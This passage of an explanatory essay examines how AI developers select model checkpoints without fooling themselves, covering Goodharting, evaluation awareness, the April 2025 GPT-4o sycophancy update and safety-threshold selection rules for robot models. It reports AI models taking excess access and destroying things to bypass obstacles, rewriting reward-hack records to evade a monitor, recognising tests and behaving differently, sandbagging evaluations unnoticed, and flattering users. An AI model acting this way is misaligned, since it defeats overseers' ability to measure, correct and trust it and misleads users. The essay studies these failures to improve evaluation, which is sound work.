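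For example, staff who used early versions of Mythos Preview saw it take more access than it should have and destroy things to get round obstacles. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such behaviour, deliberately made them unlike its evaluations, and did not adjust them against evaluation results. When Anthropic finds a subtle problem, it tries to establish the cause before changing anything. It left some behaviour alone, including the model's tendency to report wrongdoing to outsiders, because it had not studied the causes well enough.

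The separation is incomplete, because Anthropic fixes only the problems that its outer layer of tests detects. After several rounds, the remaining problems will tend to be ones that these tests are bad at detecting.

The separation can also fail by accident. A technical error let the programs that compute rewards read the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The model could therefore have learned to write reasoning that looked good, which would make that reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Anthropic does not know how much the error affected the model. The same error had affected two earlier models.

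One experiment in the update suggests how fast a test can lose its value under repeated attempts. Anthropic took records of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably detected and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to look less suspicious. With a single attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack was still detected often enough to count as a severe problem. Anthropic then allowed up to ten rounds of five versions each, showing the model the monitor's reasoning between rounds, and about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

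The experiment used rewritten records rather than new checkpoints, and the model received far more feedback than a pass or fail. Anthropic considers the repeated version unrealistically hard because the company does not train models against this monitor. The experiment still shows that a detector can work well against first attempts but poorly after 50 attempts guided by the detector's explanations.

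Anthropic concluded that the risk of Goodharting in Mythos Preview was low. It based this conclusion mainly on how it had separated its data, not on a measured gap between tests that had influenced training and tests that had not. Its evaluations had also missed the most worrying behaviour in early versions, which came to light when staff used the model for complex work. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

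OpenAI separates training from testing partly by using different attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Other models wrote these prompts, and half came from an attacker that had produced none of the training data. A second test used attackers that adapt over several turns and differ from those used in training. The company separately retests jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. Resisting those old jailbreaks shows that the fixes worked, but resisting new attackers is better evidence that the model will resist untried attacks.

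OpenAI also requires Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before its own staff can use them. Six days after publishing the card, the company revised the alignment section to clarify which evaluations it had built after training. Readers need to know this to judge the results, because training decisions cannot have been fitted to a test that did not yet exist.

### Models that recognise tests

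Keeping a test out of training does not help if the model can tell that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. If a model misbehaves in a share $u$ of real situations, recognises a share $a$ of tests, and always behaves well when it does, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

$$u(1-a)$$

Consider two made-up checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Misbehaviour in real use (%) | Tests recognised (%) | Misbehaviour in tests (%) |
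|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 20 | 4.8 |
| B | 10 | 80 | 2.0 |

A developer who chose by the test would keep B, although B misbehaves more often in real use. Adding more test questions would not fix this, because they would only measure the wrong rates more precisely.

Recent models often show awareness of being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found significant rates of both this awareness and reasoning about being graded, which the model did not always put into words. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more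 signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so these rates don't show how wrong the results are. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Metagaming directly threatens checkpoint selection when it becomes "oversight gaming", meaning that the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation is supposed to measure.

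Both measures depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers told Astra to do badly on evaluations without being noticed, it could do so. A developer who rejected every checkpoint that mentioned being tested might therefore choose one that had noticed the test but did not write that down.

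More realistic tests should reduce the problem, because tasks taken from real work are probably harder to recognise as tests than invented scenarios. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the company cautions that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

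### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Selection can also fail because nobody tests for the behaviour that goes wrong. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published a detailed account of its mistakes the following week.

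The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, so rewarding their approval can reward agreement. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give some users the new model and others the old one. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured it. OpenAI put the favourable results ahead of the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

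The A/B tests were also less independent of the new reward than they appeared, because both depended on what users liked. A model trained to win approval was therefore likely to do well in the tests. For a similar reason, a learned reward can keep rising after quality has begun to fall, and a second measure with the same bias will not reveal the decline.

OpenAI then changed its release process, which had allowed good scores to outweigh a warning. It decided that problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, could block a release even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, add evaluations for sycophancy, and offer an optional trial phase for users willing to give feedback before a release.

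### Adding safety and task scores together

Developers can combine safety and task scores in a similar way to OpenAI's old process, by adding them up. A weighted sum might take the percentage of tasks completed and subtract the percentage of unsafe responses, multiplied by a weight. For three made-up checkpoints, the choice depends entirely on the weight:

| Checkpoint | Task success (%) | Unsafe responses (%) | Sum with weight 1 | Sum with weight 2 | Sum with weight 3 |
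|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 1 | 69 | 68 | **67** |
| B | 78 | 4 | 74 | **70** | 66 |
| C | 90 | 12 | **78** | 66 | 54 |

A weighted sum makes sense if the developer can say how much extra task success would justify one more unsafe response. Few developers can, especially when the harms differ in severity. A large gain in task success can also offset any amount of harm in the sum, unless unsafe responses carry a very high weight.

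### A safety threshold, then the best task score

A threshold rule instead sets a limit on unsafe behaviour and picks the checkpoint within that limit that has the best task score. With a limit of 5%, the rule chooses B in the example above, and would do so however much C's task score improved.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, published a rule of this kind. They worked with models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. For each experiment, they prohibited one task, such as placing a wine bottle on a rack, and trained the model to hold still instead while keeping its other skills. They selected checkpoints in simulation, using ten starting positions per task, as follows:

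1. A checkpoint qualifies if it completes the prohibited task in at most 10% of attempts and its success on permitted tasks is at most ten percentage points below the original model's.
2. Among the checkpoints that qualify, the team keeps the one with the highest success on permitted tasks. If two are tied, it keeps the earlier one.
3. If none qualifies, the team drops the requirement on permitted tasks but keeps the safety limit.
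4. If no checkpoint meets the safety limit either, the team picks the one that completes the prohibited task least often.

The team then tested the chosen checkpoint from new starting positions. The rule puts safety first, and because the team published it in full, readers can see how much choice the team had. The rule's last step suits a research comparison, where every method needs a result. A developer preparing a release should replace that step with a decision to release nothing, because otherwise the rule always selects a checkpoint, however unsafe the candidates are.

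Ten attempts at the prohibited task is also a small sample. A model that really completes it 30% of the time would still meet the 10% limit in about 15% of such tests. The limit is least reliable for checkpoints close to it, and the rule will tend to choose those whenever better task performance comes with more unsafe behaviour. A stricter limit during selection leaves some margin. In the made-up example, the rule would choose A if the limit were 3%.

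The greater weakness is that a threshold covers only the situations in the test. During selection, the robot always started from the beginning of the task. Liu and colleagues later let the original model begin the prohibited task and handed control to the retrained model partway through, much as a prefilling attack starts a harmful answer for a language model. They compared versions that had learned to hold still at different points in the task:

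| Version trained to hold still | Prohibited task completed after handover (%) | Success on permitted tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only before the robot closes its gripper | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| At points spread over the whole task, with the same number of examples | 0.6 | 98.1 |
| Only once the gripper starts to close | 0.0 | 95.8 |
| Throughout the task | 3.4 | 96.9 |

These results are for one group of tasks, which involve moving a bowl to a plate. All four versions suppressed the prohibited task when they started from the beginning of it. A developer who applied the threshold rule using that test and the scores above would have chosen the first version, because it did best on the permitted tasks. But that version was also the only one that nearly always finished the prohibited task when it was already under way.

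Stopping the task is not always enough for safety either. Some of the other training methods the team tried produced models that left the bottle off the rack but dropped it. This would count as a success under a threshold on task completion, so the team measured drops and falls separately.

### A test that plays no part in the choice

A third approach keeps one safety test out of selection and uses it only on the chosen checkpoint, like the fresh test in the budget for ten checkpoints. A pass on that test then keeps its full value as evidence. In the first example, a model that passes the selection test is 50% likely to be aligned. If it then passes a second test that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, the probability rises to 90%. Repeating the first test would add little if the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the test.

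Developers who reserve a test still need another rule for choosing the checkpoint. A safety threshold suits this better than a weighted sum, because high task success then can't make up for unsafe behaviour. The reserved test should also cover different situations from the selection test. For Liu and colleagues' robots, handing over control partway through the task revealed a failure that new starting positions could not.

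If the chosen checkpoint fails and the developer tries the runner-up on the same reserved test, the test loses little of its value. It loses more with each further attempt, especially among similar checkpoints from the same run. If the developer uses the failure to change the training, the test can show whether the fix worked on that problem, but it is no longer independent evidence about the new model. The developer then needs another unused test, and should report the failure along with any later pass.
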